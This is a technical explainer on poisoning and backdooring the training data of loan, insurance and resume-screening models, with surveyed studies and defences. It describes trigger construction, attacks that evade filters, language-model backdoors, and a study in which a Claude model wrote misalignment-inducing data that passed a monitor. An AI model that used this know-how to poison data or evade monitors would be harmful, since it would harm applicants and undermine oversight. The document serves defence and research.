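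An attacker could succeed with far fewer records against a model that scores small segments separately. Suppose applicants from one ethnic group are spread evenly across ten segments, each with 200 past loans and hardly anyone from other groups. The lender approves applicants in eight of the segments, two of which have a default rate of 10%. Adding 12 invented defaults to each of those two, or 24 records in a table of 100,000, would push both above the cut-off and reduce the group's approval rate from 80% to 60%. If everyone else's approval rate stayed at 80%, the ratio of the two rates would be 0.75, below the four-fifths threshold. Comparing approval rates between groups before and after each retraining would expose the change, but checking overall accuracy would not.

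### Ordinary data errors

Lenders' data also contains many wrong records that nobody planted, but random mistakes do much less harm to a particular segment than deliberate poison does. If 1% of the lender's labels are wrong at random, that is 1,000 false labels, but by the earlier formula the 20% segment rises only to 20.6%. The 100 invented loans moved it by almost seven points because they were all in that segment and had the same label.

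*How Data Quality Affects Machine Learning Models for Credit Risk Assessment* (Maurino, 2025) measured how ordinary data errors affect models trained on a public dataset of 32,581 loans, 21.8% of which had defaulted. Maurino corrupted the training data in several ways, at rates of 30% and 50%, and tested the models on clean data. The F1 scores below combine the share of defaulters the model identifies with the share of its default predictions that are correct. A perfect score is 1.

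| Model | Clean data | 30% of labels swapped | 50% of labels swapped | 30% duplicate rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.79 | 0.56 | 0.00 | 0.96 |
| Random forest | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.21 | 0.66 |
| Single decision tree | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.21 | 0.55 |

Wrong labels lowered the score of every model, though the single tree barely changed when 30% of labels were wrong. Missing values, outliers and duplicates often raised scores. Maurino suggests this may be because mild disturbances make a model less likely to fit its training data too closely. That explanation is hard to believe for duplicates in logistic regression. Copying random rows mostly repeats information already in the data, so the fitted weights should hardly change, and a jump from 0.79 to 0.96 looks more like the result of an unintended difference between the two test runs. The ranking of models on clean data is also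 odd, since random forests usually beat logistic regression on credit data. The damage from wrong labels is more credible, but it was measured at error rates far above what a lender should tolerate, and the study did not include boosted trees.

Real errors aren't always random. Maurino cites research on US credit bureau and mortgage data in which common credit scores predicted default less well for minority and low-income borrowers, mainly because their files contained less history. A faulty import that records one branch's defaults as repaid does the same harm as a targeted attack, and no one can tell from the training table alone whether the error was deliberate.

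## Hidden triggers planted through training data

To get the 200-loan segment approved, the attacker had to outweigh 40 real defaults. A backdoor avoids this because it applies to a group with no genuine members. Suppose 2,000 of the lender's borrowers wanted money for home repairs, 2,000 chose a 48-month term and 2,000 asked to pay on the 17th. If these answers are unrelated, fewer than one borrower in 100,000 would give all three on average. Each answer is ordinary, but the combination is so rare that an attacker's planted records can determine how the model treats it.

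### How a model learns the rule

An employee with write access picks 400 risky-looking loans, enters the three answers in each and marks them all "repaid". If 30% of these borrowers had defaulted, the employee has falsified 120 labels, and the table's overall default rate falls from 10% to 9.88%.

Without the three answers, the model would predict a risk of about 30% for these loans. The training penalty for a "repaid" label at that risk is 0.36, or 143 for all 400 loans. A tree can isolate the loans with three yes-or-no questions and predict a risk of 1%, which cuts their total penalty to 4. The group contains no genuine loans, so the penalty on other loans doesn't rise. Boosting also helps the attacker, because these 400 loans count as errors until the model learns the rule.

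The combination hardly ever appears in the 20,000 untouched loans the lender uses to test the model, so the rule stays inactive and accuracy is the same as before. But any future applicant who gives the three answers will score about 1%, however bad the rest of the application looks.

Plain logistic regression, which can't isolate a combination unless some column identifies it, would struggle to learn this rule.

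### Measuring a backdoor

Two numbers describe an attack of this kind:

- Poisoning rate = m / n, where m is the number of training records the attacker controls and n is the number of all training records.
- Attack success rate = s / t, where t is the number of test cases that contain the trigger and s is the number of those that receive the attacker's chosen output.

In the example, the poisoning rate is 400 / 100,000, or 0.4%. To measure the attack's success, the lender could take 1,000 applications that a clean model declines, insert the three answers and score them with the poisoned model. If the poisoned model approves 970, the attack success rate is 97%.

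A high success rate can be misleading if the trigger values would have changed the decision even without a backdoor. If a clean model approves 300 of the same 1,000 altered applications, the backdoor accounts for only 670 of the approvals. In one of the experiments described below, on particle-physics data, the trigger values alone made a clean model predict the attacker's chosen class in most cases.

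### False labels and correct labels

The employee in the example used false labels, which the lender could discover by comparing the table with its payment ledger. In a correct-label attack, the attacker changes only the features of loans that borrowers repaid, so every label still matches the ledger.

This version is harder to carry out, and the attacker usually needs more records, because the ordinary features already explain the outcome. If a typical repaid loan has a predicted risk of 5%, the total penalty for 400 of them is only about 20, so learning the rule improves the fit much less than in the false-label case.

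### Results on loan data

*Backdoor Attacks on Transformers for Tabular Data* (Pleiter, Tajalli and colleagues, 2023) tested both versions on three transformers, the neural network design behind language models, adapted for tables. The attacker could read and alter the training data but knew nothing about the model's design. On one dataset of about 589,000 loans with 68 features, clean models predicted outcomes with 66% to 67% accuracy, and poisoning barely changed this.

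The number of records the attacker needed depended on the kind of trigger. Triggers that set three features to extreme but valid values succeeded close to 100% of the time at poisoning rates of 0.4% or less, on nearly every combination of model and dataset. Triggers that used three common values, which are harder to spot, needed rates of up to 3% in most cases. For the lender, with 100,000 records, these rates amount to 400 and 3,000 records. This assumes that success depends on the poisoning rate. If it depends more on the absolute number of poisoned records, the attacker would need a higher rate in the lender's smaller table, since 0.4% of 589,000 loans is about 2,400.

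XGBoost, the kind of model a lender is more likely to use, was about as vulnerable. Attacks on it reached a 100% success rate at very low poisoning rates in all but two of the tests. One exception was a correct-label attack on forest data, where the success rate rose slowly and reached 83%. DeepFM, another neural network, gave less consistent results on the loan data. At a poisoning rate of 3% with common values, the attack's success rate ranged from 81% to 99% over five runs.

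On the loan data, attacks with correct labels needed about twice the poisoning rate of attacks with false labels. However, Pleiter and colleagues ran their correct-label tests with a single trigger value outside the normal range, which a simple range check would catch. They didn't test correct labels with common trigger values, which would be the hardest attack to find by inspecting records. They also tried three defences, with mixed results.

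### Categorical data

Many columns in a loan table hold categories, such as occupation or type of housing. *CatBack* (Tajalli, Koffas and Picek, 2025) presents an attack that can hide a trigger in these columns as well as in numeric ones. The trigger is a shift that the attacker applies to each record, so the altered records don't all end up with the same values. With 1% of the training data poisoned, the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time in most tests. It also worked on Google's AutoML, a commercial service that builds models automatically. With 2% poisoned, it succeeded there at least about 97% of the time on all five datasets, and the service gave no warning.

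The same study found the earlier common-value attack much less reliable than the loan results suggest. At a 2% poisoning rate, the attack succeeded only 2% to 19% of the time on census income data. Its success rate on bank marketing data ranged from 24% for one transformer to 99% for XGBoost, and on card fraud data it was above 97% for every model. CatBack succeeded at least 93% of the time on the census data and at least 88% on the marketing data.

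One possible explanation is that the combination wasn't rare enough. Pleiter and colleagues had checked that no clean record in their own datasets matched the trigger, but the census table has only five numerical columns, and many people may share the most common values. If 2,000 genuine borrowers in the lender's table shared the attacker's combination and 400 of them had defaulted, adding 400 invented repayments would lower the group's default rate only from 20% to 16.7%, which is still above the cut-off.

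CatBack's main tests assume that the attacker can read the entire training table. When Tajalli and colleagues allowed access to only 10% of it, the attack's success rate stayed above 99% on the three large datasets but fell to between 52% and 83% on the marketing data, which has 11,162 records. A small lender would therefore make the attack harder, though not impossible, by keeping its table private.

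### An insurer's two datasets

*Backdoor attacks on DNN and GBDT* (Kühlem, Otten and colleagues, 2024), a study from the German insurer Debeka and the University of Koblenz, tested a neural network and a boosted-tree model on two public insurance datasets. The results differed sharply between the datasets. The first task was to predict how much a health insurance customer would claim. Adding one false record to 11,123 genuine ones could halve the prediction for a customer with the same details, and a few false records were enough to lower it for other customers who matched the pattern.

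The attacks mostly failed on the second task, detecting fraudulent car insurance claims. Changing how a claim was classified usually took at least 200 false records among 12,335 genuine claims, even when the false records were identical to that claim. When the false records shared the pattern but varied in other ways, adding 1,000 of them hardly changed the boosted trees' predictions.

Kühlem and colleagues suggest several reasons:

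- The health data had influential columns with rare categories, and few genuine records contradict a false association with a rare value. The most successful fraud pattern included a car make that appeared only three times in the training data.
- The fraud data had 32 features and the health data 12, so a pattern might need to cover more columns.
- The fraud models were simpler. Their neural network had 701 adjustable weights, compared with 52,291 in the health model.
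- The fraud models were tuned to miss as few frauds as possible, which made them slow to call anything legitimate.

The boosted-tree settings illustrate the last two reasons. The fraud model counted each fraudulent claim about 60 times as heavily as a legitimate one, so a group containing one real fraud would need more than 60 false "legitimate" records before its score dropped below one half. Each leaf also had to contain at least 170 records, compared with 27 in the health model, so a small batch of false records could not form its own leaf. When the researchers reduced this minimum to 20 and made the model more complex in other ways, it became much easier to backdoor. They changed several settings at once, so the test doesn't show how much the leaf size contributed.

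The two tasks also measure an attack's success differently. Any large drop in a predicted claim counts as success, while a fraud verdict changes only if the score crosses a threshold. A lender's decisions are like the fraud task, although an applicant already close to the cut-off needs only a small change in score.

### Customers' transactions and labelled examples

Some financial models score a customer's sequence of purchases. In *Hiding Backdoors within Event Sequence Data via Poisoning Attacks*, Kovtun, Ermilova and colleagues (2023) added chosen types of purchase to 10% of the training histories and reversed the labels on those histories. The models predicted whether a bank customer would leave, which of two age groups they belonged to, or whether they were married, but not whether they would default.

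Success depended heavily on the dataset and the model, and in some runs the backdoor didn't work at all. The dataset on departing customers contained only 3,890 histories, which may have been too few, but the attack also failed on one model with the age dataset, which had almost 30,000. The clean models were only 55% to 64% accurate on tasks where guessing scores 50%. A model that is wrong about 40% of customers already gives the attacker's reversed answer for those customers without any trigger, so only a success rate well above 40% is evidence of a backdoor.

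A purchase would be a convenient trigger because customers choose what they buy. But in one type of model, the attack worked only if the chosen purchases came last in the history. An ordinary purchase made afterwards might have disabled it. Some of the other attacks that Kovtun and colleagues tested required control of the model itself.

Tabular foundation models can pick up a backdoor from the labelled rows they use when making a prediction. In *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026) poisoned 10 of 2,000 such rows, and the attack succeeded 96% to 100% of the time. The data described network traffic, and the trigger was an artificial value far outside the normal range, which would be easier to notice in a loan table. An attacker who could only choose which genuine, correctly labelled rows the model used did not consistently reduce its accuracy.

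### Text screeners

In text, the trigger can be a phrase. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a small language model trained to answer factual questions correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. But in a fraction of the training examples, the question begins with a meaningless phrase and the answer agrees with the user. The trained model agrees with almost every wrong suggestion that follows the phrase, while its accuracy on other questions stays at about 88%.

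The trigger can also be a fact about the applicant. In *Poison Once, Refuse Forever*, Al Mamun, Alouani and Abu-Ghazaleh (2025) trained a model to refuse to summarise resumes from graduates of one university. A selection system built on that model selected those graduates at a rate 27 percentage points lower than other applicants. The graduates did nothing to activate the trigger and could not have known about it. To strengthen their attacks, Al Mamun and colleagues also added matching requests about other groups to the training data, which the model learned to answer normally.

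Poisoned examples can have no visible effect on their own but create a backdoor when contrasting examples are added. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a language model to respond only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They then fine-tuned another copy of the model on these lists, which contained no German words. This copy never answered in German. When they added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users, the fine-tuned model answered Michael in German 72% of the time and everyone else in English. Training for longer on the original 5,000 lists did not have this effect.

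Their explanation is that the poisoned examples alone don't separate the trigger from the task. Every example has both the name Michael and a request for numbers, so training can link German to either one. The clean examples have the request without the name or the German influence, which leaves the name as the better explanation. They express this in a simple regression model:

L = 1 / (1 + c/P + c/(a + qN))

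L is the strength of the backdoor, from 0 to 1. P is the number of poisoned examples, N is the number of clean ones, and q is how similar the clean task is to the poisoned one, also from 0 to 1. The constants a and c describe how hard it is to link the behaviour to the task and to the trigger during training. With P = 5,000, a = 50 and c = 1,500, L is 0.03 without clean data and 0.76 with 100,000 closely matching clean examples. The paper's constants were chosen to illustrate the effect, so the closeness of 0.76 to the measured 72% doesn't confirm the theory.

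The employer could miss a backdoor by testing a suspicious batch by itself. Suppose 500 applications from one job platform contain a trigger. A model fine-tuned only on those 500 might behave normally, but fine-tuning on them together with the other 19,500, which have the same format and serve the same task, could create a backdoor.

The percentages may not carry over to a resume screener. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned two small language models, with 4 and 8 billion weights. In nearly all tests, they adjusted only a small set of added weights, and they did not test full fine-tuning of larger models. One of the small models also learned the German backdoor without clean data when trained on 50,000 poisoned examples. Earlier studies they cite found that clean data made no difference or weakened the poison.

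Their image classifier is more like a screener because it sorts cases into classes. They marked 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 with a white patch and labelled them "7". Adding 9,000 clean images of the same digits raised the attack success rate on other digits from 9.8% to 60.5%. On the digits 0 to 4, the patch worked almost every time even without the clean images. By analogy, testing a batch of training data on its own might expose a backdoor that affects applicants for the job in the poisoned resumes but miss its effect on applicants for other jobs.

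### Getting the records in and using the trigger

The experiments assume a lot of control over both the training data and the later case that contains the trigger.

| Experiment | Control over the training data | Control over the later case |
|---|---|---|
| Pleiter and colleagues | Reads the table; alters features and, in most tests, labels | Sets one to three numerical values |
| Tajalli and colleagues | Reads all or 10% of the table; alters features and labels | Can change many columns at once |
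| Kühlem and colleagues | Adds complete records with chosen labels | Needs a customer or claim that fits the pattern |
| Kovtun and colleagues, data attacks | Adds purchases to 10% of histories; reverses labels | Makes the chosen purchases |
| Nassiri and colleagues | Alters labelled rows that the model reads | Sets the same artificial values |
| Clarke and colleagues, German test | Supplies at least about 500 examples | Includes a name in the prompt |

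An employee who can edit the lender's table could alter 400 records in minutes. However, a backdoor may require far more tampering than a simple targeted attack, since relabelling 20 defaults was enough to get the self-employed segment approved. The backdoor's advantage is that it can help applicants from any segment and causes no bad loans until someone uses it.

Outsiders face a much harder task. If a fraud ring needed 800 records instead of 400 because its labels had to be correct, it would have to obtain and repay 800 loans. If the lender earned $150 per loan, it would make $120,000 from the ring's preparation. If default were defined over 12 months, the ring would also have to wait at least a year for the labels and then until the next retraining. The broker with 3,000 past applications is better placed and can also submit new ones, but doesn't control who repays.

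The trigger must also consist of things the applicant can change. Kühlem and colleagues point out that a customer can't change their age or city without making a false statement, which could invalidate the contract. The lender's data preparation might also remove the trigger pattern, for example by deleting duplicates or dropping a rare category. Later changes in the data can weaken a backdoor, but not reliably. When Tajalli and colleagues shifted a quarter of the columns and retrained, the attack's success rate fell to 19% and 24% for one model but stayed above 91% for another.

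Resumes make the second step easy, because applicants can write almost anything in them and some already hide text in the file. The attacker's main obstacle is the labels. An outsider could send the employer 200 resumes containing a phrase, but if recruiters reject them, the model learns to associate the phrase with "not hired". A recruiter who records 2,000 outcomes could supply the labels the attacker wants and then tell chosen candidates which phrase to include.

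## Protecting and cleaning the training data

Nearly all the attacks described so far depend on someone getting false records into the training data. The defence therefore starts with who can write to it, and filters and special training methods come later. A lender or employer can work through eight steps in this order:

1. Restrict who can add or change records.
2. Record where each record came from and every change since.
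3. Hash and sign each version of the dataset.
4. Check the labels against an independent source.
5. Cap the influence of any one source.
6. Screen the records for signs of poisoning.
7. Train in a way that limits what a few records can do.
8. Test the model segment by segment.

The first five steps use facts from outside the table of features and labels, such as who made a change or whether a payment arrived. Most filters and training methods are weaker because they use only the table.

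### Controlling and recording changes

The first three steps can follow joint guidance that the US National Security Agency wrote with the FBI, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, and the cyber security agencies of the UK, Australia and New Zealand (NSA, 2025). The agencies warn organisations to protect data from the moment they take it in, against insiders as well as intruders.

The lender's model builders only need to read the loan table, and the software that imports new loans only has to add rows. Some existing rows will still need correcting, such as a loan that a clerk marked "defaulted" by mistake. The lender can require a second person to approve each correction, so that a clerk who wanted to relabel 20 defaults would need an accomplice.

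NSA recommends tracking provenance in a signed database that only accepts additions. If a clerk corrects a label, the database keeps the old record and stores the corrected one as a new entry, with a note of what changed. The lender's entries should also name the branch, broker or credit bureau that supplied the data. If a broker turns out to be dishonest, the lender can find all 3,000 of that broker's loans at once.

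A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a file. Changing even one label changes the code, so comparing codes shows whether the file has changed. An intruder who can replace both the file and its stored code would defeat this check, so the guidance adds digital signatures. The signer signs the hash with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm who signed it and that the file is unchanged. Under the guidance, the organisation signs the original data and whoever revises it signs the revision, using methods that should withstand future quantum computers.

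The lender should check the database's certificate at the start of every training run. If the check fails, the NSA advises stopping the run and auditing the whole database. The check has to cover the data the training program reads, because a malicious library could alter the labels in memory while the signature on the stored file stays valid.

### Data that was false before anyone signed it

A valid signature is evidence that the data hasn't changed since it was signed, but not that the data was true. Hashing can't stop a broker from inflating incomes, a consumer from washing a credit file, or a recruiter from rejecting a good candidate for a bribe, because the data is already false when the organisation first hashes it. A signature also can't stop an authorised clerk from signing a false correction, although it will identify the clerk.

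Some image datasets are lists of web addresses, and anyone who buys an expired domain on the list can replace the pictures there. The NSA estimates that an effective attack on one such dataset could cost as little as $60. If the curators recorded a hash of each original picture, downloaders can stop this attack by discarding any picture that doesn't match its hash.

Hashes don't help with the second attack. Wikipedia publishes snapshots at known times, so an attacker can add false text just beforehand so that the snapshot captures it before anyone corrects it. By one estimate, attackers could poison up to 6.5% of Wikipedia this way. The guidance suggests taking pages in random order or freezing edits until someone has reviewed them. Both attacks mainly threaten whoever pretrained the employer's text model, but the employer can also freeze its own records for review before each training run.

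### Checking labels and limiting each source

The lender's payment ledger covers every loan, so a program can compare all 100,000 labels with it. Checking only a sample is much more likely to miss altered labels. If a clerk has relabelled 20 defaults, a random 1% sample has an 82% chance of missing all of them (0.99 to the power of 20). Different staff should control the ledger and the labels, since a clerk who can edit both could make them agree.

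Checking the outside contractor's labels on the 2,000 disputed loans requires human judgement. The lender's own staff can relabel 200 of the loans, chosen at random, without seeing the contractor's answers. If 20 of the 2,000 labels are false, the sample has about an 88% chance of including at least one of them. A single disagreement proves little, but several in the same segment, all in the same direction, would justify relabelling the rest. The employer can have a second recruiter assess a sample of rejected applications in the same way, though two recruiters may share the same prejudices.

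A cap on each source's weight should apply within segments as well as to the whole table. Suppose the attacker's 100 invented repayments, added to the segment of 200 loans with 40 defaults, all came through one broker. That broker supplied 0.1% of the table but a third of the segment, and the segment's default rate fell to 13.3%, below the 15% cut-off. If the lender limits any broker to 10% of a segment's total weight, each invented loan counts as about 0.22 of a loan, and the default rate is 40 in 222, or 18%, which is above the cut-off.

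If one honest broker handles most of a specialised market, the cap makes the lender give up much of what it knows about those borrowers. The cap also fails if the attacker can spread records over many sources, as a fraud ring with 200 identities might. The lender should therefore identify each record's source by the login that submitted it, since anyone can type a false name into a form.

### What a filter leaves behind

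NSA recommends running anomaly detection before training and repeating the cleaning before every run that adjusts the model. Some arithmetic helps to set expectations. Suppose 300 of the lender's 100,000 records are poisoned, and a filter catches 80% of bad records but wrongly flags 1% of good ones:

- It flags 0.80 × 300 = 240 bad records.
- It flags 0.01 × 99,700 = 997 good records.
- It leaves 300 − 240 = 60 bad records in the data.

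Only 19% of the 1,237 flagged records are bad. Reviewing them all at ten minutes each would take one person about five weeks. The number of flags is also poor evidence of an attack, because the same filter would flag 1,000 records in a clean table.

Deleting every flagged record without review is faster, but it can distort the model. If the 997 good records were all genuine defaults that looked unusual, deleting them would lower the table's default rate from 10% to about 9.1%. The 60 remaining bad records may also be enough for the attack to succeed. Relabelling 20 defaults brought the group of self-employed borrowers down to the cut-off, so 60 could do the same to three such groups.

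### Outliers and harmful records

The simplest filter removes outliers. It puts all columns on a common scale, measures how far each record lies from its nearest neighbours with the same label, and removes the most distant ones. This works well against careless attackers, such as those who use trigger values outside a column's normal range. It fails against triggers made of common values and against invented loans with ordinary details, and it tends to remove genuine but unusual applicants.

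Another version flags records whose labels differ from those of most of their neighbours. In the segment of 200 loans, most are labelled as repaid, so this filter would flag the 40 real defaults and pass all 100 invented repayments.

Another defense is to reject records that lower accuracy, a method called RONI ("reject on negative impact"). The defender trains a model on a small trusted set, adds a candidate record or batch, trains again, and rejects the addition if accuracy falls on trusted test cases. This requires trusted data, and a single record usually has too little effect to measure. A more serious problem is that RONI misses poison that doesn't lower accuracy. The invented repayments raised the lender's measured accuracy by 0.12 percentage points, and a backdoor barely changes accuracy.

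The lender can adapt this method by comparing decisions instead of accuracy. It trains one model on all the data and another without a given broker's loans, then lists the segments where approvals differ. For the employer, this comparison is also better than testing a suspicious batch by itself, because a backdoor can depend on clean examples from other sources.

### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, looked for poison in the numbers that a neural network calculates internally for each record. A network that has learned a backdoor tends to amplify the trigger, because the trigger alone is enough to predict the label. Poisoned records may therefore stand out inside the network even if they look ordinary in the table. The method has six steps:

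1. Train the network on the suspect data.
2. For each label, collect the internal numbers for every record with that label.
3. Subtract their average.
4. Find the direction v in which the results vary most.
5. Score each record by how far it lies along that direction: score = ((r − average) · v)², where r is the record's list of internal numbers.
6. Remove the highest scorers and train again from the beginning.

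The number to remove is 1.5 times the defender's upper estimate of how many records are poisoned, so the method needs such an estimate.

In tests on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs with 5,000 training images per class, 250 poisoned images made the network misclassify over 90% of test images that contained the trigger. After cleaning, that error rate was within one percentage point of a clean model's. The method didn't work when Tran and colleagues applied it directly to the pixels instead of to the network's internal layer. A boosted-tree model has no comparable layer, so a lender using one would have to train a neural network just for screening.

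Their theory also suggests small attacks are harder to find. It guarantees separation if the squared distance between the average clean record and the average poisoned one is at least 6σ²/ε, where ε is the poisoned share of the records with that label and σ² is the largest variance of either group in any direction. At a share of 5%, the averages must be about 11σ apart. The earlier backdoor in the lender's table used 400 records among about 90,000 labelled "repaid", or 0.44%, which raises the required distance to about 37σ. The method may still work below that distance, but without the guarantee.

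Pleiter and colleagues found this defence the most effective of the three they tried on tabular data. They applied it to TabNet, one of their three transformers, using 64 internal numbers per record. Poisoned and clean records mostly formed separate groups, except in the particle-physics data, where the common trigger values made even a clean model misclassify records. In the forest data, the groups were less clearly separated with common trigger values than with extreme ones.

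They then simulated an attacker who knew about the defence and used the values most common among records that already had the target label, so the poisoned records resembled their new class more closely. The defence failed in most of these cases. On the forest data, the poisoned records still formed a visible group, but a clean class produced a similar pattern, so a defender could easily have removed the wrong records.

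Another of their defences repairs the model instead of the data. It removes the neurons that are least active on clean records, then fine-tunes the rest. On the forest data, removing neurons cut the attack's success rate from 99.7% to 1.7%, but also cut accuracy from 95.4% to 70.2%. After fine-tuning on 20,000 clean records, accuracy recovered to 92.1% and the attack's success rate rose to 4.2%. The researchers decided when to stop removing neurons by measuring the attack's success rate, which a real defender couldn't do without knowing the trigger.

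*Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) reported a worse failure of spectral signatures, using poisoned images that looked like ordinary members of the target class. The defence searched 800 images, 100 of them poisoned, and flagged 135. Even though the researchers had limited the search to the correct class, it found none of the poisoned images for most pairs of classes and almost half in the best case.

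People still use and adapt the method. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies it to models that process computer code. *SCRUB-FL* (2026) leaves the scores unsquared and flags only those well above the average. This version can miss poisoned examples, because the sign of the direction is arbitrary and they may score well below the average instead.

### Trimmed-loss regression

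Jagielski and colleagues designed their 2018 defence, TRIM, for linear regression. It assumes that n of the N training records are good and searches for the n records that a single model can fit best:

minimise L(I, θ) over θ and I, where I contains exactly n of the N records

θ stands for the model's weights, I for the chosen subset, and L for the average squared error on that subset plus the usual penalty on large weights. Trying every subset would take far too long, so TRIM alternates between two steps. It fits a model to n randomly chosen records, measures the error on all N, keeps the n with the smallest errors, and fits again. Neither step can increase L, so the process settles down, though perhaps not on the best subset.

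TRIM kept the model's error within 1% of a clean model's under attacks meant to spoil predictions for everyone. Its error was up to 1,295 times lower than that of Huber regression, a standard method for noisy data, and up to 71 times lower than RONI's. Ordinary robust statistical methods are designed for accidental noise, but these attackers chose their records to do damage.

TRIM needs a good estimate of how many records are poisoned. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (2020) tested estimates from 0% to 10%. When the estimate was too low, poisoned records stayed in the data, and when it was too high, TRIM threw away genuine records. Errors rose in both cases.

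More seriously, the loans that fit the model worst may be the ones the lender most needs. At the poisoned segment's predicted risk of 13.3%, a real default has a training penalty of 2.02, while an invented repayment has a penalty of 0.14. A trimming method based on these penalties would remove all 40 real defaults before any of the 100 invented loans, and the segment would then look risk-free.

### Why the table alone is not enough

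Suppose a hospital arranges home-repair loans for its staff, all over 48 months and payable on the 17th, and 400 nurses repay theirs in full. The training table now links those three answers to low risk, just as it did when the lender's employee planted them as a backdoor. The two tables could match row for row, even though the pattern reflects genuine repayments in only one of them.

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, argue that without further assumptions about the data or the attack, nobody can distinguish a backdoor trigger from a natural feature. They support this with examples rather than a formal proof. In one, they pasted hats onto pictures of cats in the training data and left the labels correct. The model then tended to classify pictures as cats when they added a hat. In another, they changed nothing in the training data, yet adding a tennis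 ball to a picture made the model classify it as "tennis ball".

Every defence relies on an assumption that an attacker can try to break. Detection with spectral signatures assumes that poisoned records separate from clean ones in the network's internal representations. Other methods assume that a trigger is small, or that poisoned records never improve accuracy on clean cases.

Khaddaj and colleagues assumed that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. A feature's strength is how much adding one training record that contains it changes the model's output on other records that contain it. The advantage of this assumption is that a weak trigger would also make a weak backdoor. They estimated strength by training 100,000 models on random subsets of CIFAR-10, each usually half of the dataset, and then removed the 10% or 20% of images most closely linked to the strongest feature.

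In all eight of their attack tests, the retrained model classified at least 83% of triggered images correctly. With their reimplementation of spectral signatures, the figure ranged from 13% to 86%. A method that assumes poison doesn't help clean accuracy did about as well as theirs in six tests, but reached only 71% in one where the poisoned images had correct labels. Their own assumption also failed at first in one test, because half the dataset already contained so many poisoned images that adding another made no difference. Using smaller subsets fixed this.

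The computing time would deter most lenders, since 100,000 models at a minute each would take one machine 69 days. The method would also flag the nurses if their loans were the strongest feature in the table. The lender can settle the question faster by contacting the hospital and checking the payment ledger.

### An attacker who can practise against the filter

In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic asked one of the company's Claude models to write training examples that would teach a small experimental model to behave in ways its developers didn't want, which researchers call misalignment. The examples also had to pass a monitor similar to the ones Anthropic uses to screen real training data, and Claude could test its attempts against the monitor. Given enough attempts, Claude succeeded, mostly by hiding the bad behaviour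 in fiction and role-play.

This is weak evidence about credit models. The researchers deliberately made the game one-sided, the monitor was one of several defences Anthropic uses, and nobody deployed the resulting models. The target was a language model's general behaviour, whereas a lender's model outputs a probability from a table that has no place for fictional text. The employer's model is a little closer because it reads text, but it also only sorts applications into two classes.

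Practicing against the filter could plausibly help an attacker here also. If a filter misses 20% of bad records and the attacker can keep submitting variations, each accepted record takes about five attempts. The attacker would need about 1,500 attempts to get 300 false records into the table, and a program could make those quickly. The lender should therefore restrict access to its filter as tightly as access to its labels, and avoid telling outsiders which records it rejected.

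### Voting among separately trained models

Robust training limits the effect of any poison that gets through. The lender can start with simple measures, such as requiring more records in each leaf of a decision tree. NSA also suggests adding good data to outnumber the bad. In the poisoned segment, 100 more genuine loans with a 20% default rate would bring the apparent rate back to 15%. But a lender that used to decline this segment has few new loans to add, and artificial variations on the existing records would multiply the poison too. If the poison is a backdoor, the extra clean data may even strengthen the hidden rule.

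Another suggestion in the guidance is to combine several models, in the hope that the poison affects only some of them. An ordinary random forest gives little assurance of this, because a record typically reaches 63% of the trees. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, turned the idea into a guarantee by letting each record reach only one model:

1. Calculate a number from each record's contents and use it to assign the record to one of k groups.
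2. Train one model on each group.
3. Have all k models classify a new case and take the most common answer.

A record's group must depend only on the record itself. If the lender assigned records to groups in order, inserting one record could shift all the later ones into different groups and affect every model. Training must also always produce the same model from the same records.

Suppose the lender trains 250 models, and 160 vote to approve an applicant while 90 vote to decline. Each inserted record affects one model. At worst it turns an approval into a refusal, which reduces one side by a vote and increases the other by a vote. After r inserted records, the worst possible result is 160 − r to 90 + r. Approval still wins if:

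160 − r > 90 + r, so 2r < 70, so r < 35

Inserting up to 34 records therefore cannot change the decision. With 35, the vote could tie at 125 to 125, and the result would depend on how the lender breaks ties. The same limits apply to deleted records. An altered record counts as a deletion and an insertion, because the new version may land in a different group, so the decision is safe against up to 17 altered records.

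Poisoning within the guaranteed limit can't change the answer, but the answer may still be wrong. The guarantee applies to each applicant separately, so a vote of 130 to 120 withstands only four inserted training records. According to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), the protection also covers backdoors, as long as the trigger wouldn't have fooled a model trained on clean data.

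Accuracy falls because each model learns from so few records. Levine and Feizi measured this on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, an easier collection of handwritten digits. The last column gives the number of insertions or deletions that could be made with at least half of the test images still classified correctly.

| Dataset | Models | Average images per model | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes withstood |
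|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 23.2% | 44.5% | None |

On CIFAR-10, increasing the number of models from 50 to 250 reduced both their combined accuracy and the number of changes they could withstand, because weaker models' predictions differ more often. For comparison, the single network that Tran and colleagues trained on the whole dataset was 92% to 93% accurate, though its design was different.

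With 250 models, the lender would train each on about 400 loans, 40 of them defaults. A segment of 200 loans would contribute less than one loan to the average model, so the models couldn't learn much about small segments. This makes small segments harder to poison, but it also discards the detail that boosted trees are good at using. The share of votes for approval isn't a default probability, so the lender would need another model to set prices.

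The general method wouldn't guarantee protection against relabelling 20 defaults, since that counts as 40 changes. A second version from Levine and Feizi handles false labels better. It assigns records to models by their features alone, so a false label affects only one model, and all the models can learn general patterns from the whole dataset without its labels. On CIFAR-10, 250 such models together were 90.3% accurate, and their predictions for half the test images withstood 124 false labels. This version assumes that the features are trustworthy, so it could help against a clerk or recruiter who falsifies labels, but not against a broker who inflates incomes.

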